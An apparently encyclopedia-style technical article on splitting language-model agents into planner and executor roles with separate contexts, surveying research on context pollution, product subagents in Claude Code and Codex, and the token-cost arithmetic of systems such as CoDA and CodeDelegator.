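# Planner and executor with separate contexts in language-model agents, and what isolation does against context pollution

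## Language-model agents and the split between planning and execution

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code or editing files, and chooses each step based on the earlier ones. In the simplest design, one model both plans and carries out the work, and everything it reads and writes accumulates in a single text. Since about 2023, researchers have divided the work between a planner, which breaks the task into sub-tasks, and an executor, which carries them out. Since late 2025, several groups have also given the two roles separate texts, so that search results and failed attempts never reach the planner. Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer a related arrangement. It is still unclear how much of the reported improvement comes from the separation itself and how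 much from other changes made at the same time.

### The agent loop

A language model generates text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word or part of a longer one, and a thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. The *context* is all the text the model uses to produce its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the record of the work so far. The *context window* is the largest context a model accepts. The agents behind Anthropic's research feature had a limit of 200,000 tokens in June 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Windows have since grown. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives that OpenAI model's window as 1.05 million tokens.

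The model retains nothing between calls. If a fact from step 3 matters at step 30, it has to be in the context then.

To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments (a search engine and a query, say). The program around the model runs the tool, adds the output to the context, and calls the model again. With c(t) for the context at step t, the loop is

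c(t+1) = c(t) + (response, call, output)

where the plus sign means "append at the end". The response is whatever text the model writes before acting, usually some reasoning, and the output is what the tool returns. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer in place of a call. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, use nearly the same rule, but they also track the state of the environment: a tool call can change a file or a database record, and that change exists outside any context. Two agents can therefore have separate contexts and still overwrite each other's files.

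The rule never removes anything, so the context only grows, and every call sends all of it to the model again. Eisele (2026), in *More Context, More Cost?*, describes twenty requests that start at 10,000 tokens and grow by 10,000 each time. The last request contains 200,000 tokens, and the twenty together total 2.1 million. In general, if the context starts at c₀ tokens and each step adds k, then n calls take in n·c₀ + k·n(n−1)/2 tokens, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the price by caching the unchanged beginning of a context, but caching does not shorten the text on which the model conditions its output.

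### One question in one context

A *multi-hop question* requires finding several facts one after another. To answer "Which river flows through the birthplace of the composer of *Fidelio*?", an agent must first identify the composer (Beethoven), then look up his birthplace (Bonn), and then find the river there (the Rhine). A current model would answer this from memory, so the example only illustrates the steps needed for questions about more obscure subjects.

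Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and question take up 1,000 tokens, each response with its call takes 100, and each search returns 4,000 tokens of documents. The last figure is realistic, since it is about the length at which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoDA*, observed a marked drop in performance.

| Model call | What the model writes | Tokens in the context at that moment |
|---|---|---|
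| 1 | A search for the composer of *Fidelio* | 1,000 |
| 2 | A search for Beethoven's birthplace | 5,100 |
| 3 | A search for the river at Bonn | 9,200 |
| 4 | The answer: the Rhine | 13,300 |

At the fourth call, search results make up 12,000 of the 13,300 tokens in the context, and the answer depends on a few words of them. The plot summary of the opera and the composer's biography are still in the context, as a failed search would be. An agent that plans and executes in one growing context like this is a *single-context agent*. The concern with such an agent is *context pollution*, in which material that the current decision does not need makes the decision worse.

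### The planner, the executor and the wall between them

With two roles, the *planner* receives the same question and writes a sub-task, "Find out who composed *Fidelio*". The program opens a new context for the *executor* containing only some instructions and that sub-task. The executor searches, reads 4,000 tokens of documents and returns "Ludwig van Beethoven". The program then discards the executor's context and appends only the sub-task and the result to the planner's context. The planner writes the next sub-task, about Beethoven's birthplace, and a new executor starts without the first executor's context.

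If each exchange adds 100 tokens, the planner's context grows from 1,000 tokens to 1,300 during the task. An executor that also starts with about 1,000 tokens of instructions never holds more than about 5,200. The *peak context*, the largest number of tokens in any single context during the task, falls from 13,300 to 5,200. But the system makes ten model calls where the single-context agent made four, and the planner has to rely on three short messages. If an executor confused two composers, the planner would have no documents to check for the mistake.

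*Context isolation* means giving each role its own context, so that only chosen messages pass between roles. In a *handoff*, one role passes a task description or a result to another.

Splitting roles and splitting contexts are independent design choices. *CodeDelegator* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier code-writing systems that first sketch a program's skeleton and then fill it in. These systems plan and implement in distinct stages but use one context for both, so the error messages from building step one are still present when the model plans step two. A single agent with a single role can also split its context by dropping its conversation from time to time and starting a new session with an empty one. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compares this arrangement with an agent that keeps its conversation going.

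Isolation can also work in only one direction. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Claude Code feature called "fork", in which a separate worker inherits the entire conversation so far, does a side task, and returns only its final result. This keeps the worker's clutter out of the main agent's context, but the worker still inherits the main agent's clutter.

Liu and colleagues use the same model as planner and executor, and only the context differs. A different system with a similar name, *CODA* (2025), operates graphical software with a planner based on a 32-billion-parameter model and an executor based on a 7-billion-parameter model. When a planner-executor system beats a single-context agent, the gain may come from the explicit plan, a second model, extra computation or the isolation of contexts. A comparison that changes all of these at once cannot separate their effects.

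### How the split developed

ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, set the pattern for the single-context agent. The model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation, and each observation informs the next thought. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) treat ReAct as the canonical control loop for agents that work by prompting alone. Xu and colleagues criticize it because a single linear trace prevents independent steps from running in parallel and early errors accumulate along it.

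Several systems in 2023 separated planning from execution, for reasons that had little to do with context pollution. Plan-and-Solve, by Lei Wang and colleagues, prompted a model to write out a plan and then follow it, in one context and without tools. ReWOO separated the plan from the tool calls to avoid the overhead of returning to the model after every result. HuggingGPT used a language model as a controller that passed pieces of a job to specialist models, such as those for images or speech. Some later work also aimed for efficiency. Xu and colleagues describe a system with separate planner, caller and summariser roles, in which smaller models could compete with a larger one that did everything itself. Plan-and-Act (2025) applied the split to long tasks on websites, with a planner that writes sub-tasks in ordinary language and an executor that turns them into actions.

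Early agents were mostly scripts around a fixed model. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift over the same years towards training the model itself to plan and use tools, chiefly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how well things went, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more probable. For an agent, the state it responds to is its context, an action is a stretch of text or a tool call, and the *policy* is the rule, set by the model's parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The method is attractive for long tasks because nobody has to write out a correct sequence of steps in advance.

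In late 2025 and early 2026, concern about the context became the explicit motive for separating planning from execution. Earlier systems had used isolation (Xu and colleagues mention Smurfs, which isolated failed branches of a search), but it is the central idea of *CoDA* (Liu and colleagues, December 2025) and *CodeDelegator* (Fei and colleagues, January 2026). *CoDA* trains one model by reinforcement learning to play both roles in question answering. *CodeDelegator* uses existing models without further training, and keeps a permanent "Delegator" that never writes code while starting a new "Coder" for each sub-task. Both papers attribute the failures of single-context agents on long tasks to the shared context.

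### Subagents in current products

Makers of coding tools had by then been doing something similar for months. A *subagent* is a model call with its own fresh context that another agent starts as if it were a tool. In June 2025 Willison recorded the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and found a tool called "dispatch_agent", which launched a second agent that could search and read files but not change them. The main agent had to put everything the second one needed into a single detailed prompt, and it got a single message back, with no further exchange possible. In October 2025 Willison asked Claude Code to document the page templates of a software project with subagents. It launched five and combined their reports into one file. The subagents used between 55,400 and 116,100 tokens each, about 422,000 in all.

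Claude Code's subagents had become more elaborate by July 2026 but followed the same principle. Anthropic recommends using one when a side task would flood the main conversation with logs, search results or file contents that nobody will need again. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a developer who is building a new feature and needs to know how an existing service handles logins. An ordinary subagent starts with its own instructions, a task message from the main agent, and usually the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of its version-control status. It does not receive the conversation or the files that the main agent has already read. It can start its own subagents, up to a fixed limit of five levels. Anthropic also warns that many subagents returning detailed results can fill up the main context, so saving space there depends on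 keeping reports short.

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026. Willison (2026) judged them very similar to Claude Code's and observed that coding agents now widely support the pattern. OpenAI's *Subagents* names context pollution as a reason for using them and says that they consume more tokens than a comparable single agent. By September 2026, OpenAI let the model delegate on its own initiative in its ChatGPT Work product at the highest setting, Ultra; at most other settings the user had to ask. OpenAI also offers subagents to outside developers in beta, with GPT-6.2 Astra among the supported models. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the tree of subagents has no fixed depth limit.

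These products differ somewhat from the planner and executor in the research papers. Their main agent can usually call tools itself as well as delegate, and much of the appeal of subagents is speed, because several can run at once. OpenAI advises developers to use subagents for independent tasks and to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent. It also notes that subagents share one file system, so agents that edit the same files have to coordinate. The *Fidelio* question has only short, dependent steps, so OpenAI's advice would keep it in a single context, whereas Liu and colleagues apply isolation to multi-hop questions like it. The two positions are compatible if the choice depends on how much text each step adds to the context, but a product guide and a worked example are not enough to establish that.

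Anthropic has recently become more sparing with subagents. *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that a number of companies had done better after folding routers, planners and specialist subagents back into the main loop. In comparisons across several of these deployments, a single agent that loads extra instructions only when needed frequently beat the subagent design on quality, and often on cost and delay too. One company's customer-facing agent had a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed replies and made a consistent tone hard to maintain. Many of the subagents existed because each team or problem type had its own, so the findings count against splitting by habit more than against isolation itself. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work in disposable contexts, for agents that struggle with too many tools or conflicting instructions, and for cases where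 an overfull context measurably reduces a single loop's performance.

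## What context pollution is and how it is measured

Whether the leftover search results in the *Fidelio* example did any harm is an empirical question, and answering it takes a definition that an experiment can test. For a given decision, let C be the full context and N the part of it that the decision needs. Context pollution is present if

P(correct | C) < P(correct | N)

In words, the same model would decide correctly more often if it saw only the part it needs. The difference between the two probabilities measures the size of the effect. Text that adds expense and delay without making the decision worse is not pollution. Because N depends on the decision, the same passage can be pollution at one step and necessary at the next.

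### How the definitions differ

Liu and colleagues define the problem separately for planning and execution. In *strategic context pollution*, raw documents obscure the goals and results that should guide the choice of the next sub-task. In *execution context redundancy*, the agent still carries the history of every earlier sub-task while it works on the current one. In the *Fidelio* case, the opera's plot summary is strategic pollution while the agent decides what to look up next, and redundancy while it reads about Bonn. Their account of redundancy includes extra tokens and delay as well as interference from unrelated text, but only the interference is pollution in the sense used here.

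Fei and colleagues define pollution as the "progressive dilution of task-relevant information" in a shared context. This definition covers the text but not its effect on the model's decisions. By that standard, almost every long agent run is polluted, since the useful share of the context shrinks with each tool call. But a model may still make good decisions in a diluted context, and one misleading sentence can cause a bad decision even when there is little dilution. Dilution is therefore better treated as a possible cause of bad decisions than as the definition of pollution.

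*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) gives a formula close to the one above, with the user's messages in place of N. A conversation is polluted if, on average, the model is less likely to respond correctly when it is given its own earlier messages as well as the user's than when it is given the user's alone. The formula works when the user has supplied everything the task requires, but not when the model needs facts that appear only in the record of its own tool calls, as tool-using agents often do.

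Researchers have used "context pollution", or related terms such as "context rot", for at least five problems: a long context, irrelevant or misleading text, instructions far back in the context, the model's own past mistakes, and false statements that the model later treats as true. An agent can have one of these problems without the others.

### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by putting filler between the facts and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three variables from a list of fifty. To check whether a model could still find the facts in the long version, they asked it in separate runs to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice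 problems at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%.

The filler essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, Llama lost 48 percentage points on the addition task, and Mistral-7B, another small model, lost 30 on school mathematics. The researchers then masked the filler so that the models could not use it, leaving the distance between facts and question as the only change. Losses at 30,000 masked tokens still ranged from 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the model and the task. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias about position in a text.

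Larger models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on the mathematics. These results show that length can do harm without any distraction, but all of the models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm it does in a current model.

Du and colleagues tried a remedy closely related to context isolation. They had the model recite the relevant facts, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is a handoff from a model to itself, and it worked because the recitation lost almost nothing. They warn that it depends on accurate retrieval, which many real tasks do not allow.

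### Irrelevant and misleading text

An agent's context is more likely to contain search results than blank space, and most of those results are about the right subject but don't contain the answer. Chroma, a company that sells search tools, calls such results *distractors* in its technical report *Context Rot* (2025) and distinguishes them from text unrelated to the question. Chroma hid a sentence in a long document and asked 18 models about it, using eight document lengths and eleven positions for the sentence, in a total of 194,480 calls.

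One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The distractors gave advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy compared with the same kind of document without one, and all four together lowered it further. Distractors lowered accuracy more in longer documents, and some were consistently worse than others. When the models failed, Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is more dangerous for a planner because nothing in it suggests that another search is needed.

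Chroma's results on unrelated text are less clear. Accuracy fell as the document grew, and it also changed when the researchers shuffled the document's sentences. A sentence that blended in with its surroundings was harder to find in one set of documents, but blending in made hardly any difference in the other. Chroma acknowledges that two sets are too few to settle the matter. The models were current in mid-2025 and are now several generations old. The distinction between unrelated text and near misses still matters for experiments, because a study that pads a context with neutral prose will probably understate the effect of near misses.

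### Instructions that lie far back

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, ran a small padded-context experiment in which the same replies could be read in two quite different ways. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters, 100 arithmetic word problems of six operations each. At the top of the context, they asked the model to finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the number. Between this instruction and the problem, they inserted ordinary prose without digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. They ran each problem twice at each of five context lengths, for 200 calls per length.

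| Tokens in the context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The arithmetic did not get measurably worse, although the data cannot exclude a change of about four points over the whole range. But the answer line was missing from 51 of the 200 longest-context replies, and 47 of those 51 had the right number. An agent's next component is usually a program, and one that looks for the answer line would reject all 51 replies, even though a person reading them would find almost nothing wrong. Whether this model suffers from context pollution at 63,000 tokens therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts a missing answer line as a failure.

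The experiment covers only one model, at its lowest reasoning setting. Anchan and Sen stored only the last 200 characters of each reply, so they could check whether the output limit had cut replies off only by inspecting those endings, which showed no clear sign of it. The padding both lengthened the context and moved the instruction away from the problem. Repeating the instruction beside the problem would separate the two effects. Anchan and Sen predict that this would remove most of the rise, but they did not test it.

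*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) provides some indirect support. It tested whether models followed a formatting instruction while working on another task. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the reply. When the other task was school mathematics, compliance with one of these instructions fell by 17 points in two models and by 50 in a third. Compliance with prohibitions, such as a rule against commas, stayed at or near 100%. Making the instruction more prominent raised compliance by 13 to 21% when the other task involved long news articles. The proposed explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every token, while a closing phrase matters only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else.

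Over many turns, the pattern reverses. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept following rules to include something but gradually stopped following rules to leave something out. One explanation is that an agent must keep suppressing a habit to avoid it, while the original rule receives less weight as the context grows. Another is that agents imitate their earlier replies. Each reply that includes a required element gives the agent an example to follow, but a reply without bullet points doesn't visibly demonstrate the rule against them. The experiment could not fully separate these explanations.

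If imitation matters, the two sets of findings are compatible. The padded contexts of Anchan and Sen contained no earlier answer lines for the model to copy. A working agent's context would contain many, so the agent might follow its required format more reliably than their model did, but a prohibition such as "never edit the production database" would be at risk. A planner with a short context would keep both format rules and prohibitions nearby, and so would an executor with a fresh context, provided someone included them.

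### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even without any pollution. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The number of steps at which success falls to a level s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. At 98%, it has an even chance of getting through about 34. Evidence that the context has done harm therefore has to be a fall in the accuracy of individual steps, not just a low success rate on long tasks.

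Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for a fall in accuracy over successive turns in a task that requires no planning. They gave the model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Accuracy per turn declined over the course of the task. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

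Even when the history was entirely correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Errors in the history lowered it further, and more errors had a larger effect. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model continuing a text full of mistakes tends to make another. Length had little effect on larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

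Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. For models that do not reason first, removing the earlier history also reduced the problem. Since current agents generally reason before they act, the classic form of self-conditioning may affect them less than it did the models of 2025. The addition task is also much simpler than debugging, where an agent has good reason to consult its earlier attempts.

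A later study, Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), shortened the history instead of corrupting it. It tested nine older or small models, up to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on tasks that included keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying edits to a string. In the standard condition, the model saw the full history; in the other, it saw a shortened history and a carried-over record of the current state. The log-odds of success fell by 0.44 for each doubling of the number of steps with the full history, and by 0.69 with the shortened one. The faster decline with the shortened history fits badly with a simple explanation based on clutter.

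Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Its full histories consisted largely of the task itself, with no large body of irrelevant text, and cutting them removed the models' record of their own work. In the notation above, the shortened context was smaller than N. The result is a good reason not to truncate an agent's history mechanically, but it doesn't show what would happen if one removed only the parts that no later step needs.

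### False statements that become facts

Self-conditioning raises the rate of new errors. A context can also preserve a particular error, which the model then repeats or builds on. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for this in 150 real chatbot conversations. They had GPT-5.2 produce 729 replies in those conversations and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag replies damaged by something in an earlier response. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. The researchers checked a sample by hand.

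In 27 cases, the model carried over false facts from an earlier reply. In 39, it kept its earlier interpretation of the task despite a new instruction, and in 30 it reused unsuitable code. In one example, a user had received code for a data-visualization method called UMAP and asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model reused a distance measure from the UMAP version, which introduced a bug. Without its previous response in the context, it wrote correct code.

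Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier responses with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases in the three largest groups disappeared. This makes it unlikely that length caused them, but the test is weaker than it may appear, because a model can hardly repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context. Using correct responses of the same length would be more informative, because the model would still have something plausible to rely on.

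More recent models have the same weakness. *Agentic Context Management* includes tests on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, although most of its detailed results come from GPT-5-mini. In one benchmark, a simulated user reveals a programming problem piece by piece, and the model often commits to a wrong interpretation early. On problems the researchers selected for difficulty, GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% with its full history and 64.4% after a separate call extracted the requirements from the user's messages and rebuilt the context around them.

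Pollution also affected that separate call. When its input included the model's earlier replies while it extracted the requirements, accuracy on two of three tasks was worse than with no intervention. An instruction to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap, but withholding the replies did. This may be the most useful of these findings for agent design, because it suggests that keeping an executor's clutter out of a planner's context works better than asking the planner to disregard it. None of these studies tested a GPT-6 generation model, so the size of each effect in today's strongest agents remains uncertain.

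### The CodeDelegator pilot

The experiments described so far change the context and measure the effect on the answer. Fei and colleagues motivated *CodeDelegator* with a pilot study that only observed agents at work. They used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both the agent and the customer. One version of the agent followed ReAct and made one tool call at a time. The other followed CodeAct and acted by writing Python code, which leaves longer traces of code and error messages.

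Harder tasks need more steps, and that alone would produce longer contexts in failed runs. To account for this, Fei and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often four other models had solved them, in four attempts each. This gave 17 easy, 20 medium and 13 hard tasks.

| Difficulty | ReAct: success | ReAct: average context | CodeAct: success | CodeAct: average context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.2% | 7,800 tokens | 82.4% | 12,400 tokens |
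| Medium | 62.5% | 10,500 tokens | 60.0% | 16,300 tokens |
| Hard | 19.2% | 10,700 tokens | 26.9% | 21,100 tokens |
| All | 60.0% | 9,400 tokens | 59.0% | 15,700 tokens |

In the CodeAct runs, longer contexts were associated with lower success on the easy and hard tasks, but there was no clear pattern on the medium ones. Fei and colleagues infer that accumulated traces reduce performance.

The comparison between the two agents gives little support to the claim that context pollution does harm. The percentages correspond to four runs per task, so CodeAct succeeded in four fewer runs out of 68 on the easy tasks, two fewer out of 80 on the medium ones and four more out of 52 on the hard ones. That is two fewer out of 200 overall, with contexts that were two-thirds longer, and on the hard tasks, where it did better, its contexts were twice as long. Fei and colleagues suggest that the flexibility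 of code makes up for the pollution. This may be true, but if a hidden benefit could have cancelled out the harm, these results cannot demonstrate that the harm occurred.

Sorting tasks by difficulty doesn't establish that longer contexts cause failure either. Tasks within a group still differ, and tasks that are equally hard for four other models may not be equally hard for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even repeated runs of a single task would not settle the question. Suppose that in one run the agent misunderstands a fare rule, tries a booking, receives an error, tries again, and eventually gives up. The misunderstanding causes both the long trace and the failure, and the trace itself may have contributed nothing to the failure. Fei and colleagues measured context length at the end of each run, so their measurement includes everything the agent wrote after it had gone wrong.

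A stronger test would stop a run between two sub-tasks and continue it in two copies, one with the full context and one with the finished sub-task's debugging traces removed. Both copies would share the same task and history. Anchan and Sen use a similar paired design in a later experiment on bookkeeping. The pilot shows only that long contexts and failure occur together in some groups of tasks, which one would expect with or without pollution.

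### When the same trace is noise and then evidence

Suppose an executor tries to install a software package, runs into a permission error, and after several attempts finds a setting that works. The 200 lines of installation log are irrelevant when the planner next decides which analysis to run. Ten steps later, a second package fails to install. The log now contains the likely cause and the solution, and an agent that has lost it will repeat the whole search. A filter that judges the log without considering the decision at hand therefore can't be right both times.

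*Agentic Context Management* measured the effect of dropping all of the model's own earlier messages. This helped in the benchmark where the user's messages contained the complete problem. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, it reduced success to 0% for every model tested, because the results of tool calls existed only in the deleted messages. Rebuilding the context more carefully prevented this failure, but none of the methods tried on those tasks did better than keeping the full context.

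In *CodeDelegator*, the planner receives a brief diagnosis in place of the discarded trace only if the attempt failed. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may lose details that could have helped it decide whether to retry, and they justify the loss by citing their pilot. In the installation example, the sub-task succeeded, so the planner would receive no diagnosis. The working setting would reach the planner only if the executor happened to mention it in its summary, when nobody had a reason to ask for it.

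## How an agent with isolated planner and executor contexts works

In *CoDA*, the planner receives only the executor's answer, whereas *CodeDelegator* adds a diagnosis when a sub-task fails. *CoDA* uses one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in both roles, and its only tool is a search engine over a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The system is simple enough to follow call by call.

### Two contexts for one model

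Before its t-th decision, the planner's context is

C_P(t) = {Q, (task₁, result₁), …, (taskₜ₋₁, resultₜ₋₁)}

where Q is the user's question and each pair holds a sub-task and the answer that came back. From this the model writes either the next sub-task or the final answer. The notation leaves out the standing instructions and the planner's own reasoning, which also take up some space.

The executor's context, C_E, starts with only the sub-task. The executor writes a search query, and the program adds the retrieved documents to C_E. The executor then *refines* the documents by writing a short summary of what is relevant to the sub-task. If the summary is not enough, it can search again in the same context. Otherwise it gives a result, often just a name, and only that result passes to the planner.

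Refining does not shorten the executor's context. The documents are still there when the model writes its result, and a second search adds another batch. They are removed only when the program discards the whole context.

A simpler remedy would be to keep one context and delete each batch of documents after use. Liu and colleagues reject this because a model trained to act on full histories would then have to act on histories with gaps. Their objection holds only when training and use differ. A developer could also delete the documents during training, and Liu and colleagues limit their objection to models that have not been trained this way. *CoDA* also matches training to use, by training the model in the two separate contexts that it will later use.

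### The bus-station question

One test question is where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the company that produced the film *A Cosmic Christmas* has its headquarters. The table shows how *CoDA* works through this question but omits the standing instructions.

| Model call | What the context contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, first call | The question | Sub-task 1: which company produced *A Cosmic Christmas*? |
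| Executor 1, first call | Sub-task 1 | A search for the production company |
| Executor 1, second call | Sub-task 1, the search, 20 documents | A one-sentence summary, then "Nelvana" |
| Planner, second call | The question, sub-task 1, "Nelvana" | Sub-task 2: in which city does Nelvana have its headquarters? |
| Executor 2, all calls | Sub-task 2, then the documents from its search | "Toronto, Ontario" |
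| Planner, third call | The question and two sub-tasks with results | Sub-task 3: where do Greyhound buses leave from in Toronto, Ontario? |
| Executor 3, all calls | Sub-task 3, then 20 documents | "Toronto Coach Terminal" |
| Planner, fourth call | The question and three sub-tasks with results | The final answer: Toronto Coach Terminal |

Executor 3 has no information about the film. It can still do its job because the planner wrote "Toronto, Ontario" into the sub-task. If the planner had asked for the bus station "in that city", nothing in the fresh context would have identified the city.

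The last result also depended on an inference the planner could not check. The executor's source document describes a bus service between a Manhattan hotel and the Toronto Coach Terminal, and the executor correctly inferred from this that Greyhound buses leave from the terminal.

Liu and colleagues compared this run with one by AutoRefine, a single-context agent that also summarises its search results but keeps the documents in its context. AutoRefine searched for the entire question at once. The results included pages on a Christmas fun run in Liverpool and on a bus manufacturer, and AutoRefine concluded that Sony Pictures Animation had made the film. It then looked up Sony's headquarters and answered "Culver City".

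AutoRefine made its decisive mistake right after its first search, when its context held one batch of 20 documents, as many as *CoDA*'s first executor had when it correctly found Nelvana. This timing does not support Liu and colleagues, who blame the accumulation of unfiltered text in a single context. The two agents had searched for different things, and only *CoDA* had broken the question up before searching, so the example is better evidence for decomposition than for isolation.

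### What the split saves

Suppose a question takes five hops, and each hop needs one search that returns 4,000 tokens of documents. A single-context agent ends with 20,000 tokens of documents in its context. In the split system, each executor holds at most 4,000 tokens of documents and returns a 100-token result, so the planner ends with 500 tokens of results.

Liu and colleagues state this in general terms. Let H be the number of hops, h the number of searches within one sub-task, L_doc the length of the documents from a search, and L_res the length of a result. The largest context is then about

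- H·L_doc for the single-context agent, and
- max(H·L_res, h·L_doc) for *CoDA*.

In a standard language model, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the context's length. Liu and colleagues therefore square both expressions and present the results as the time each system needs. For the five-hop question, the results are 400 million and 16 million, a 25-fold reduction.

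The "max" in the formula selects the largest single context, which is the right measure for memory use and for checking whether the text fits in the window. Time depends on all the contexts combined, including those of the five executors. Liu and colleagues give formulas for the first two rows of the table below. The other rows are a separate calculation based on the same assumptions.

| Measure | Single context | Split contexts | Ratio |
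|---|---|---|---|
| Largest context, in tokens | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 |
| Square of the largest context | 400 million | 16 million | 25 |
| Squares summed over all contexts | 400 million | 80 million | 5 |
| Document tokens, each counted once | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Input tokens over all calls, with 1,000 tokens of instructions in each | 66,000 | 37,500 | 1.8 |

Across the five executors and the planner, the total work that grows with the square of context length falls about 5-fold, not 25-fold. In general, when the results are short, this work falls by roughly a factor of H. Much of a model's other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, and isolation may not reduce that work at all. If the provider caches the earlier part of a context, both systems process each document once.

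The last row totals the input tokens across all calls, assuming no caching. The single-context agent makes six calls and the split system makes sixteen, so the split system sends its instructions far more often. It still reads fewer tokens in total when the documents are long. But in *CoDA*'s main experiments, each search returned only three documents. At 200 tokens per document, the length used in the long-context tests, each search would return 600 tokens, and the totals would be 15,000 for the single context and 20,500 for the split. Isolation would then increase the number of tokens read, so it would be worthwhile only if it led to better decisions.

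The single-context formula also assumes one search per hop, while the formula for *CoDA* allows for h searches. If sub-tasks often need two or three searches, a single-context agent would accumulate those documents too, and the formula would underestimate the length of its context. The planner's context also grows. With 100-token results, it would reach 4,000 tokens after 40 hops and be the largest context in the system from then on.

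### How much each role can see

*CoDA* hides the executor's work from the planner and the planner's history from the executor, but other systems hide less. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, an agent made of four modules that share a written memory. The planner reads the memory, chooses a tool and writes an instruction for it. The executor runs the tool. A verifier then checks whether the output is valid and whether the memory is sufficient to answer the question. If the memory is insufficient, the program adds a structured record of the turn, including any errors, and the planner reads the updated memory before its next turn. Once the verifier finds the memory sufficient or the turns run out, a generator writes the answer from the same memory.

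AgentFlow's memory is much tidier than a raw transcript, partly because its search tools return summaries. But the planner still reads a record of every failed attempt, whether or not it is relevant to the next step.

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects only the planner's context. The main model reasons towards an answer and writes a search query whenever it lacks a fact. The program then pauses it and calls the same model separately, with the query, the retrieved pages and the reasoning so far. This separate call analyses the pages and writes a short passage, and only that passage enters the main line of reasoning. Unlike a *CoDA* executor, the separate call has the original question in its context, so it can judge which details will matter later, but its context also includes any mistakes the main model has made so far.

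Forks in Claude Code have the same one-way arrangement. Anthropic recommends them when an ordinary subagent would need too much background to be useful. A fork starts with the same text as its parent, so it can reuse the parent's cached context. This makes it cheaper than a fresh subagent for tasks that need that background. Writing the background out again in a task message would be expensive and would probably lose some of it.

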